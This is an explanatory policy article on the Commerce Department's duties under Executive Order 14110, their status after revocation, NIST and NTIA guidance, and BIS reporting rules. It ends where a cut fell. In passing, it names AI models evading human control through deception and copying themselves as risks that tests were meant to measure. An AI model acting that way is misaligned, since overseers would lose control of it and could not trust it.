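# The U.S. Commerce Department's Role under Executive Order 14110 and after Its Revocation

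## What did the order ask of the Commerce Department, and how was it revoked?

Executive Order 14110, "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence", was President Joe Biden's main policy instrument on AI. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after returning to office. An executive order is a written instruction from the president, chiefly to federal agencies, and this one was unusually long. The Congressional Research Service's *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (2024) counted more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, while Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements.

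Much of the technical and regulatory work went to the Department of Commerce, mostly to four of its agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical standards and guidelines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and surveys the industrial base for national defense. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the president on telecommunications and internet policy, and the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) examines patents. NIST's press release that day, *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities*, described the department's share as a combination of reporting requirements and voluntary measures.

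### The assignments

Biden set most deadlines in days from the signature. Counting forward from 30 October 2023, the text of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) gives this schedule:

| Section | Responsible | Task | Days | Due |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.1(a) | NIST | Guidelines for safe AI development and for red-teaming | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| 4.2(a) | Secretary (BIS) | Require reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters | 90 | 28 January 2024 |
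| 4.2(c) | Secretary (BIS) | Propose a rule on reporting foreign customers' large training runs | 90 | 28 January 2024 |
| 4.2(d) | Secretary (BIS) | Propose a rule on identity checks by foreign resellers of U.S. cloud services | 180 | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | NIST | Begin work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 180 | 27 April 2024 |
| 4.5(a) | Secretary (NIST) | Report on labeling, detecting and tracing synthetic content | 240 | 26 June 2024 |
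| 4.6 | NTIA | Consult the public and report to the president on open-weight models | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| 5.2(c)(i) | USPTO | Guidance on inventorship when AI helps to invent | 120 | 27 February 2024 |
| 5.2(c)(ii) | USPTO | Further guidance on AI and intellectual property | 270 | 26 July 2024 |
| 5.2(c)(iii) | USPTO | Recommendations to the president on copyright | 270, or 180 after a Copyright Office study if later | 26 July 2024 at the earliest |
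| 9(b) | NIST | Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy | 365 | 29 October 2024 |
| 11(b)(i) | Secretary (NIST) | Plan for international work on AI standards | 270 | 26 July 2024 |

Red-teaming is structured testing to find an AI system's flaws and dangerous capabilities. DNA-synthesis companies make genetic sequences to order, and screening means checking both the sequence and the buyer. Synthetic content is material that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, are widely available. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits what anyone can learn about an individual from data about a group.

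Under section 4.1, NIST had to write companions to two of its existing frameworks. The companion to its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework would cover generative AI, and the companion to its Secure Software Development Framework would cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models. NIST also had to launch an initiative on measuring harmful capabilities, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and help make testing environments available.

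Other deadlines depended on when Commerce finished earlier documents. Guidance on synthetic content was due 180 days after the section 4.5 report, and a progress report on international standards was due 180 days after the standards plan. If Commerce finished that plan on its due date, the progress report was due on 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation.

### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

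The reporting duties, the red-teaming guidelines and the open-weight study all depended on one term. Section 3(k) defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model that meets five conditions:

- it is trained on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, meaning that it learns from raw data without human labels;
- it contains at least tens of billions of parameters;
- it is applicable across a wide range of contexts;
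- it "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit," high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The definition's examples of such tasks were making it substantially easier for non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities across many targets, and evading human control through deception. Safeguards, such as training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, did not exempt a model from the definition.

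A definition based on capabilities is hard to apply to a model that nobody has trained yet, so Biden set interim thresholds for the reporting duties, which applied until the secretary of commerce set technical conditions. They covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were primarily biological sequences. They also covered any computing cluster in a single data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

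The lower biological threshold is hard to reconcile with the definition. Genetic sequences are hardly "broad data", and a model trained mostly on them may have far fewer than tens of billions of parameters.

### Guidance, compulsion and emergency powers

Three kinds of legal authority stood behind the assignments. They matter because each left something different behind when the order went.

Most of the work was guidance, such as a NIST document on red-teaming, that NIST, NTIA and USPTO could publish under their ordinary powers without a presidential order. Biden set the agenda and the timetable, and companies did not have to follow the guidance. Some of it might have become mandatory, though. In section 4.3, Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, then told White House officials to coordinate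 steps toward requiring all or part of those guidelines.

The developer reports were based on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president require companies to provide information about the industrial base for national defense. Under section 4.2(a), the secretary had to require companies to describe their training of dual-use foundation models, report who held the weights and how the weights were protected, and share red-team results. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model. In January 2024, Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024) listed use of the DPA among the 90-day tasks that the White House counted as complete.

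Biden based the cloud rules on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute that lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. He used an existing emergency rather than declaring a new one for AI. In a letter printed in the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told the Speaker of the House that he was taking further steps under the emergency over malicious cyber activity declared in Order 13694 of April 2015. Trump had already extended that emergency to cloud services in Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. Biden gave the commerce secretary all the IEEPA powers needed to carry out the cloud provisions, but the 90-day and 180-day deadlines were only for proposing regulations, which are drafts for public comment and not binding.

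### Two orders in January 2025

Order 14148, "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", revoked Order 14110 in one line, item (ggg) of section 2 in the text printed in the Federal Register (2025). Most of Order 14148 is a list of Biden's orders and memoranda, 78 of them by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The opening statement of purpose concerns diversity programs, the border, climate policy and inflation, and gives no reason specific to AI.

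Three days later, with Order 14110 already revoked, Trump signed Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The note to the federal statutes reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* and Trump's March 2025 letter to the Speaker both attribute the revocation to Order 14148. People often call Order 14179 the revocation order, and the White House helped to start the confusion. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), listed revoking the Biden order among the things that "today's executive order" did.

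Section 5 of Order 14179 required the president's science adviser, the special advisor for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. With the agency heads, they were to identify actions that "are or may be inconsistent with, or present obstacles to," the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If they could not do so immediately, they were to grant every available exemption in the meantime.

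A second review ran alongside it under section 3(b) of Order 14148, which required the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council to examine all federal actions taken under any of the revoked orders and take steps to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. The directors also had 45 days to send Trump a list of other Biden orders to rescind, and he revoked more of them in March 2025 in Order 14236.

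That list covered presidential orders, not agency actions. Neither January order required anyone to publish a list of the agency actions under review, and no such list seems to be public. Order 14179 names only two documents for revision, both memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how agencies use and buy AI. Anyone who wants to know what the reviewers concluded about a particular Commerce document has to trace that document separately.

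### What the revocation left standing

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* explains that a president can undo a predecessor's order with a new one, immediately and without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written the old order into statute. Congress had not done that for Order 14110, so from 20 January Commerce no longer had a presidential instruction to meet the remaining deadlines, and BIS could no longer cite section 4.2 as a reason to demand reports.

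During an earlier change of president, the law firm Venable (2016) advised that a president cannot cancel an agency's final actions by executive order. They stay in force until the agency changes them under the relevant statute or a court overturns them. How hard it is to withdraw a document that an agency has already published depends on the kind of document. The Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?* reports, from a 2016 Congressional Research Service analysis, that a new president can immediately direct agencies to withdraw discretionary guidance. Repealing a regulation takes longer. Under the usual procedure for making binding rules, which Bowers and Sheffner (2021) describe in *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*, the agency publishes a proposal, takes comments, and issues a final rule that generally takes effect at least 30 days later.

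This protection mattered little for Commerce because its reporting and cloud rules were still proposals when Trump took office. Withdrawing the guidance was legally easy, but someone still had to do it. Barack Obama faced the same problem in 2009 when he revoked two of George W. Bush's orders on rulemaking, so he separately instructed agencies to rescind the rules, guidelines and policies that implemented them.

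Neither January order could change statutes. The DPA and IEEPA remained law, as did the U.S. Code chapter titled *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, which derives from an act of January 2021 and includes a subchapter on Commerce's AI activities. Biden and Trump both took their definition of AI from that chapter.

The revocation also left in place powers that presidents had delegated in other orders. Neither Order 13694 nor Order 13984 is on the list of revoked orders. In his March letter to the Speaker, printed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump confirmed that the cyber emergency "remains in effect". The legal basis for regulating foreign use of American cloud services therefore remained after he revoked Order 14110, which had applied it to AI training.

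### The case for and against revocation

The White House gave its reasons in the fact sheet of 23 January, arguing that Biden's order had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and that its burdens on companies would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. It added that AI systems must be free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

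This overstates what Commerce's share of the order did, since most of the tasks bound agencies and the one immediate duty on developers was to report. It is more reasonable as a worry about where the order was heading, given the proposed cloud rules and the planned move from voluntary to mandatory guidelines. The complaint about bias fits better with the order's sections on equity and civil rights, most of which fell to other departments. It has little to do with compute thresholds or foreign cloud customers.

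*Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*, an Associated Press report (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025), quotes one critic of Order 14179, Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office under Biden. She said Biden's policies had aimed to protect both innovation and the public. She called the order "backward looking" because it told agencies to review initiatives "that are already helping people, with an implicit intent to unwind them". She was mainly concerned about Americans' rights and safety, and expected an answer within 60 days, the deadline for revising the two OMB memoranda. Her argument is therefore chiefly about the government's own use of AI, and less about Commerce.

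O'Brien and Parvini write that much of the 2023 order had set off a sprint of studies across the government, which was largely done by January 2025. The major part still in effect was the requirement that developers of the most powerful models share information with the government. On this account, Commerce lost little of its finished work but most of its information about the companies. The revocation also had an effect before any review began. Eric Gastfriend, who directed the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump revoked the order. Two days after the revocation, the law-firm alert *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) discussed how the new administration would handle the projects under way.

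### The AI Action Plan

Gastfriend called Order 14179 "a placeholder" until the administration had a full strategy. Section 4 of the order gave the three advisers who led the review 180 days, until 22 July 2025, to submit that strategy to the president as an action plan. The White House released it on 23 July as *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*.

The plan has three pillars: accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing for companies, describes the plan's approach as deregulation, faster permitting, government procurement and export control. The plan consists largely of recommended policy actions, so agencies have to carry them out under powers they already hold. Commerce again has a large role. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence*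 page notes that many of the recommended actions name NIST, the agency that did most of the guidance work under Biden.

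## What guidance and reports did Commerce publish, and are they still in use?

Commerce published nearly all the guidance Biden assigned it, most of it on time or within days of the deadline. The department formally withdrew few of these documents after the revocation. USPTO has replaced one and NIST is revising the framework behind another, but most of the rest remain as voluntary guidance. In the table, "no change known" means that there is no known notice of withdrawal or replacement. It does not imply that the current administration endorses the document.

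| Output | Due | Published | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Left online; NIST is revising the parent framework |
| NIST's secure software companion (SP 800-218A) | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | No change known |
| NIST's global standards plan (AI 100-5) | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Apparently revised in 2025 |
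| NIST's synthetic content report (AI 100-4) | 26 June 2024 | November 2024 | No change known; no sign of the follow-up guidance |
| NTIA's open-weights report | 26 July 2024 | 30 July 2024 | No change known; NTIA has a new task |
| NIST's differential privacy guidelines (SP 800-226) | 29 October 2024 | Draft December 2023, final March 2025 | Finished after the revocation; no change known |
| NIST's work on DNA-synthesis screening | Start by 27 April 2024 | Started February 2024 | Trump ordered a new version of the related White House framework |
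| USPTO's inventorship guidance | 27 February 2024 | 13 February 2024 | Withdrawn and replaced in November 2025 |
| USPTO's patent-eligibility guidance | 26 July 2024 | 17 July 2024 | Supplemented in late 2025 |
| USPTO's copyright recommendations | 26 July 2024 at the earliest | No sign of publication | None to withdraw |

### The generative AI profile

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before Biden's order. It did so under the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), so the revocation did not affect the framework's legal basis. The framework divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each with categories and subcategories. A profile applies the framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), usually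 called AI 600-1, is the profile for generative AI.

It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. A footnote suggests one way to group them:

- **Faults in models:** confabulation, meaning confident falsehoods; dangerous, violent or hateful content; harmful bias and homogenization; and third-party components, such as datasets, that nobody has properly vetted.
- **Misuse by people:** easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; damage to "information integrity" through misinformation and disinformation; obscene or abusive content; and unhealthy relations between people and AI systems, such as over-reliance.
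- **Effects on society:** environmental impacts and violations of intellectual property.

The twelfth risk, to data privacy, appears in all three groups.

NIST listed only risks for which it saw evidence in mid-2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems, so parts of the document are now out of date. For example, it cited research in which language models gave minimal help with biological weapons beyond what a search engine offered. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both released models with extra biological safeguards because they could no longer rule out that the models would help a novice make such weapons.

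Most of the profile consists of tables of suggested actions, a little over 200 in all. Action GV-1.3-007, for example, is to devise a plan to halt development or deployment of a system that poses "unacceptable negative risk". In the code, "GV" stands for the govern function, "1.3" for the subcategory on how much risk management an organization needs given its tolerance for risk, and "007" for the seventh action in that subcategory. Tags link the action to three of the twelve risks (weapons information, information security and information integrity). A company worried about weapons information can look up every action with that tag. A line below the table assigns the action to people responsible for governance and oversight.

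The company also decides what counts as unacceptable. NIST gives no threshold, and nobody checks that a plan exists. The profile's coverage is uneven too, because the public working group behind it concentrated on governance, content provenance, pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. NIST addressed testing models for misuse separately, in AI 800-1.

### The unfinished revision

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to revise the framework "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, copy in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies). The stated aim was to protect free speech and keep "social engineering agendas" out of the AI that the government buys.

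The framework itself might need only modest edits. The clearest target is the category Govern 3, which calls for prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. The White House did not mention AI 600-1, where removing the unwanted subjects would require much larger changes. Three of its twelve risks (information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts) overlap with those subjects, and NIST uses the risks as tags throughout the tables. Even the plan to halt a dangerous system is tagged with information integrity. NIST could remove a few words and keep the risks, or drop the risks and rebuild the tables.

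NIST has been slow to revise the framework. Its *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a presentation from March, lists the revision among the agency's tasks under the plan, and in August 2026 NIST still described a revised version as in progress. Meanwhile, the agency has kept building on the old version. In June 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still offered version 1.0 and AI 600-1, alongside a concept note of 7 April for a new profile for critical infrastructure operators. The new profile is to be guidance, whereas Biden had wanted to move toward mandatory guidelines for them.

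Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, objected to the instruction as soon as the plan came out. IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* quotes him as saying, "There is no reason to weaken the AI Risk Management Framework." The revision would weaken the framework if NIST removed suggested actions on bias or deceptive content along with the vocabulary, because companies would lose practical advice. They would lose little if NIST removed only the vocabulary.

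The outcome matters beyond voluntary users because a Texas AI law that took effect on 1 January 2026 refers to the profile. A company facing an enforcement action under that law can defend itself by showing that it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile (AI 600-1) or a comparable framework. A new edition would therefore change the terms of that defense without a vote by the Texas legislature.

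Anyone searching for NIST's guidance now has to try both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an order that the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to replace the first term with the second, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, though some agencies still use the old term. By the next day NIST had renamed its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In a bulletin of 9 November, NIST (2026) used the new label for a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine-learning systems, open for comment until 18 December.

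### Labeling and detecting synthetic content

AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, surveys three main approaches to reducing those risks. NIST circulated a draft in April 2024 and published the final version in November, about five months after the deadline. Biden had asked for a report to two White House officials, so Commerce may have sent them a version earlier.

**Provenance metadata** is a record attached to a file that states who or what made it, when, and with what edits. To make tampering detectable, software computes a short fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature and detect later changes to the content. The signature proves that nobody has altered the record since signing, but the record could have been false from the start. Many platforms strip metadata on upload, and screenshots don't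 preserve it, so its absence proves nothing. A detailed record can also expose a photographer who needs to stay anonymous.

**Watermarking** puts a signal in the content itself. An image generator can shift pixel values by amounts too small to see. For text, a common method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half at each word and makes the model more likely to choose from one half. A detector with the key counts how many words came from the favored half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would fall in that half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7, so a count of 140 is almost certainly not due to chance.

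Paraphrasing or translating text weakens its watermark, and cropping or compressing an image can do the same. Short or predictable passages leave little room for a watermark. Someone who works out the watermark's pattern can forge it on genuine material. Public detectors make checking easier, but they also let an attacker keep editing until the watermark disappears. Users of open-weight models can often switch watermarking off.

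**Detection** needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. Developers train a classifier on real and synthetic examples, then use it to score new items. Such classifiers do worse on compressed or edited files and on output from generators missing from their training data. When few items are synthetic, false alarms can also outnumber correct flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures are synthetic, and a detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 95 synthetic pictures and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six of its flags are wrong.

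NIST found that no technique was sufficient alone and treated the techniques as complementary, with the value of each depending on the use. It also covered ways to stop generators from producing child sexual abuse material, such as filtering training data, prompts and outputs. AI 600-1 cited a finding that common training datasets contained hundreds of known images of such abuse.

Section 4.5 of the order gave Commerce 180 days after submitting the report to issue guidance on authentication and detection. OMB then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own content. Commerce's guidance would have been due on 23 December 2024 if it had submitted the report on time, or in May 2025 counting from the report's publication in November. If Commerce had used its full time, OMB's deadline would have fallen in June 2025 at the earliest. There is no sign that either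 document was ever issued.

Trump's policy on synthetic media is narrower and centers on the courts. In the Action Plan, the White House recommended that NIST consider turning its deepfake evaluation program into a formal guideline and a voluntary forensic benchmark. It also wanted the Justice Department to explore a standard like the proposed Rule 901(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, as Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* describes. Under that proposal, if one party produces enough evidence that an item is an AI fake, the other must show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

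NIST's *Guardians of Forensic Evidence* page, updated in August 2026, describes a guideline still in development and a planned request for information on how forensic examiners work. The evaluation method addresses one of the weaknesses in AI 100-4 by training detectors on fakes from older generators, then testing them on fakes from both older and newer ones, including blurred and compressed files. A "challenge kit" of sample media and scoring software is meant to teach examiners to validate tools themselves.

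One of the kit's main measures is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item. This measure is useful for comparing tools, but a court also needs to know how often the detector flags genuine items as fake at the threshold the examiner used, which the measure does not show.

### Open-weight models

NTIA asked for public comment in February 2024, received more than 300 responses, and published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, on 30 July, four days after the deadline. Biden had written in the order that publishing weights can bring substantial benefits to innovation but also lets users remove a model's safeguards.

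NTIA judged open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what closed models and other existing technologies already make possible. If a model gives someone planning a poisoning no more help than a search engine does, its marginal risk for poisoning is small, even if its answers look alarming. Openness is harder to defend for sexual images of real people and of children, because people can run an open image model privately and without filters. NTIA treated that harm as already present.

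NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being, because it thought the evidence was too thin to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. The government would collect evidence about capabilities and risks, evaluate it against thresholds for particular dangers, and act if a threshold was crossed, possibly by restricting access to weights. NTIA also considered how restrictions would affect small companies and researchers that build on open models, and organizations with sensitive data that can run them on their own machines.

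People who favor tighter control object that nobody can recall published weights, and that by the time monitoring shows a model is dangerous, copies have spread widely. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one's marginal risk, so a series of small increases may add up to a large risk that no single review would catch. Supporters of open models, by contrast, complain that NTIA kept restrictions available without setting the thresholds that would trigger them, which left developers and investors to plan around the uncertainty.

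The irreversibility objection is the stronger of these. A partial answer is that closed models have usually reached new capabilities first, so testing them gives some months of warning. But that requires the government to have information from developers and the staff to use it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Briefing Materials* (2024), prepared for the incoming administration, lists requested increases for fiscal 2025 of $3 million for an AI policy lab at NTIA and $48 million for AI research, testing and standards at NIST. The order that had required developers to report was revoked about a month later.

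Biden's last export rule on AI, which BIS issued in January 2025, took the same approach to open weights as NTIA. It controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

The Action Plan then moved from tolerating open models to promoting them. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the White House says open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards, and it lets developers choose between an open and a closed release. NTIA's new task is to bring stakeholders together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called this support unexpected, since some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from shared American knowledge.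 Both administrations declined to restrict open weights, but the plan's section on open models has no counterpart to NTIA's thresholds, so it doesn't state when the government would reconsider.

### Software, privacy, standards and DNA

SP 800-218A adds AI-specific practices to NIST's existing advice on secure software. For example, it recommends that developers protect model weights and training data from theft and tampering, and check the data for signs of poisoning before training. AI 100-5 sorts possible subjects for international AI standards by how ready the underlying science is. NIST appears to have issued a revised edition in 2025.

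NIST finished SP 800-226 in March 2025, more than four months after the deadline and six weeks after the revocation, which is good evidence that the agency did not need the order to continue the work. SP 800-226 covers differential privacy, where a number called epsilon (ε) measures the protection. In the basic definition, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. That factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, about 2.7 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is hardly a guarantee. NIST also explains how to evaluate a vendor's claimed ε. If the vendor protects single records and one person contributed 100 of them, that person's effective ε can be 100 times the advertised figure.

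In February 2024, NIST began working with the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, a nonprofit, on technical standards for screening DNA synthesis orders. The White House science office published the broader screening framework that April. In May 2025, Trump gave that office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but it did not publish a new version by the 3 August deadline. The White House continued to support screening, recommending in the Action Plan that institutions with federal research funding use only suppliers that screen orders and verify customers.

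### Patents and copyright

USPTO's February 2024 guidance on inventorship is the clearest example of withdrawn guidance. American patent law recognizes only human inventors, so the office had to decide how much a person must contribute when AI does part of the work. The office required a significant human contribution to every patent claim, judged by the test courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor.

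On 28 November 2025, USPTO rescinded that guidance in full and replaced it. Examiners now treat AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment, and apply the ordinary test of conception, which is whether a person formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. They apply the joint-inventor test only where several humans worked together. The change removes a special requirement for AI-assisted work, but as written, it may require more of a lone inventor, because someone who prompts a model and refines its answer could perhaps show a significant contribution without having conceived the whole invention.

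USPTO has kept its July 2024 eligibility guidance, which explains, with three worked examples, when a claim involving AI is a patentable application and when it is only an abstract idea. In late 2025, USPTO added to the guidance by making *Ex parte Desjardins* a precedent. In that decision, an appeals panel accepted that a better way of training a model to learn new tasks without losing old ones can be a patentable improvement.

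USPTO seems never to have issued its copyright recommendations. They were to follow a study by the Copyright Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, not Commerce. When Trump revoked the order, the Copyright Office had published only the first part of the study, on digital replicas of people, and USPTO's deadline had not yet arrived. The second part, on whether AI output can be copyrighted, came out nine days later. The third, on training with copyrighted works, appeared in a pre-publication version in May 2025.

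## What became of the reporting duties for AI developers and cloud providers?

Commerce could publish guidance without a presidential order, but it needed legal powers to make companies report, and it never fully used them. BIS sent AI developers one mandatory survey in January 2024, then proposed two rules that year, one for cloud providers and one for developers. Neither rule is known to have been finalized or withdrawn, so both were dormant in late 2026. In November 2026 BIS regulated part of the cloud business, but under export law and for a much narrower set of customers.

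### What the thresholds meant in practice

The eleven and a half days that a threshold-size cluster needs to train a threshold-size model come from a simple division:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

No cluster runs at its theoretical peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 40% of peak, a plausible figure for a well-run training job, a cluster just large enough to require reporting would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to train a model that just meets the reporting threshold for models.

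Nvidia's H100, the leading training chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so it takes about 100,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold. The order did not specify a precision, and at 8-bit precision the chip is about twice as fast, so about 50,000 would be enough.

The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold of 10^26. A thousand H100s running at 40% of peak would cross it in about three days, so small companies and some universities could reach it.

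BIS wrote in its proposed rule for developers (Federal Register, 2024) that the general threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". But in February 2025 xAI released Grok 3, which the research group Epoch AI estimated took more than 4 × 10^26 operations to train. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts between 45 and 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. There is no official count for late 2026, and developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training. A reasonable guess is that a dozen or more models exceed the threshold, including most of the largest labs' flagships.

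### From one survey to a standing duty

BIS sent its survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. The DPA required them to answer, and it punishes willful refusal with a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. BIS has not published the recipients' names or their answers.

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed to replace this one-time exercise with a permanent one. The procedure would have worked as follows:

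1. **Notice.** A company would email BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October if it was carrying out, or planned within six months, a training run or cluster acquisition above the thresholds. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October, so most plans would appear in two notices.
2. **Questions.** BIS would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. They had to cover training, model weights, red-team results and a fourth topic: other information about safety, reliability or national security.
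3. **Corrections.** The company would have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify one.
4. **Follow-up.** A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm that each quarter for seven quarters before it could stop.

BIS also adjusted the thresholds:

| | Order 14110 | BIS proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
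| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster network | Over 100 Gbit/s, in a single data center | Over 300 Gbit/s |

The higher network-speed threshold would have excluded clusters with links between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. "Without sparsity" meant companies should ignore the higher speeds chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

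BIS made some sensible drafting choices. The duty to notify applied to any AI model above the threshold, so a company did not first have to decide whether its unfinished model was a dual-use foundation model. "Training" included fine-tuning, which is further training after a model's main run, and "company" could include a university or research center.

The reporting burden looks light. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the survey. With 15 companies, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly two months of one employee's work.

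Companies had more reason to worry about leaks. BIS would have held red-team results and descriptions of how each leading lab protected its model weights, information valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The DPA forbids publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense, but that ban would not prevent hacking. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it.

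### Did the Defense Production Act allow this?

Section 705 of the DPA lets the president obtain information from anyone as "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to enforce or administer the act. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. In 2012, Barack Obama delegated it to Commerce through Executive Order 13603, and BIS uses it to survey critical industries, typically about their employment, supply chains, finances and research.

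Republican lawmakers and industry groups objected that Biden was using a law about military supply to regulate the safety of commercial software. In March 2024 a House subcommittee held a hearing on the order under the title "White House Overreach on AI". The legal argument is that section 705 serves the rest of the act, which is mainly about getting the country the goods it needs for defense. An ordinary industrial survey assesses whether companies can produce enough of something. BIS wanted indefinite quarterly reports on products the military might never buy, and it hardly needed red-team results on biological weapons to assess the supply of AI models.

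In its proposal, BIS argued that the government needed to know whether suitable AI models would be available, reliable and secure against tampering, because makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software were already using AI. It said the government also had to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who used such models to develop weapons. For that purpose, BIS wanted test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and models' ability to copy themselves.

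The statute's definition of "national defense" supports BIS's position because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, though BIS did not quote the sentence about critical infrastructure.

The words "in his discretion" also support BIS's authority. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* in June 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, but they still respect discretion that Congress has expressly granted. BIS had a strong legal basis for asking about clusters and the security of weights, but a weaker one for the open-ended fourth topic, which would have let it ask about almost any safety matter. No court ruled on whether BIS had the authority to ask these questions.

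Trump has not read the Defense Production Act narrowly either. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes DPA money going to a gas pipeline, power lines and coal plants. But these projects are a poor precedent for AI reporting requirements, because they use the act's financing powers and the act's definition of national defense explicitly includes energy production.

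### Is computation the right thing to measure?

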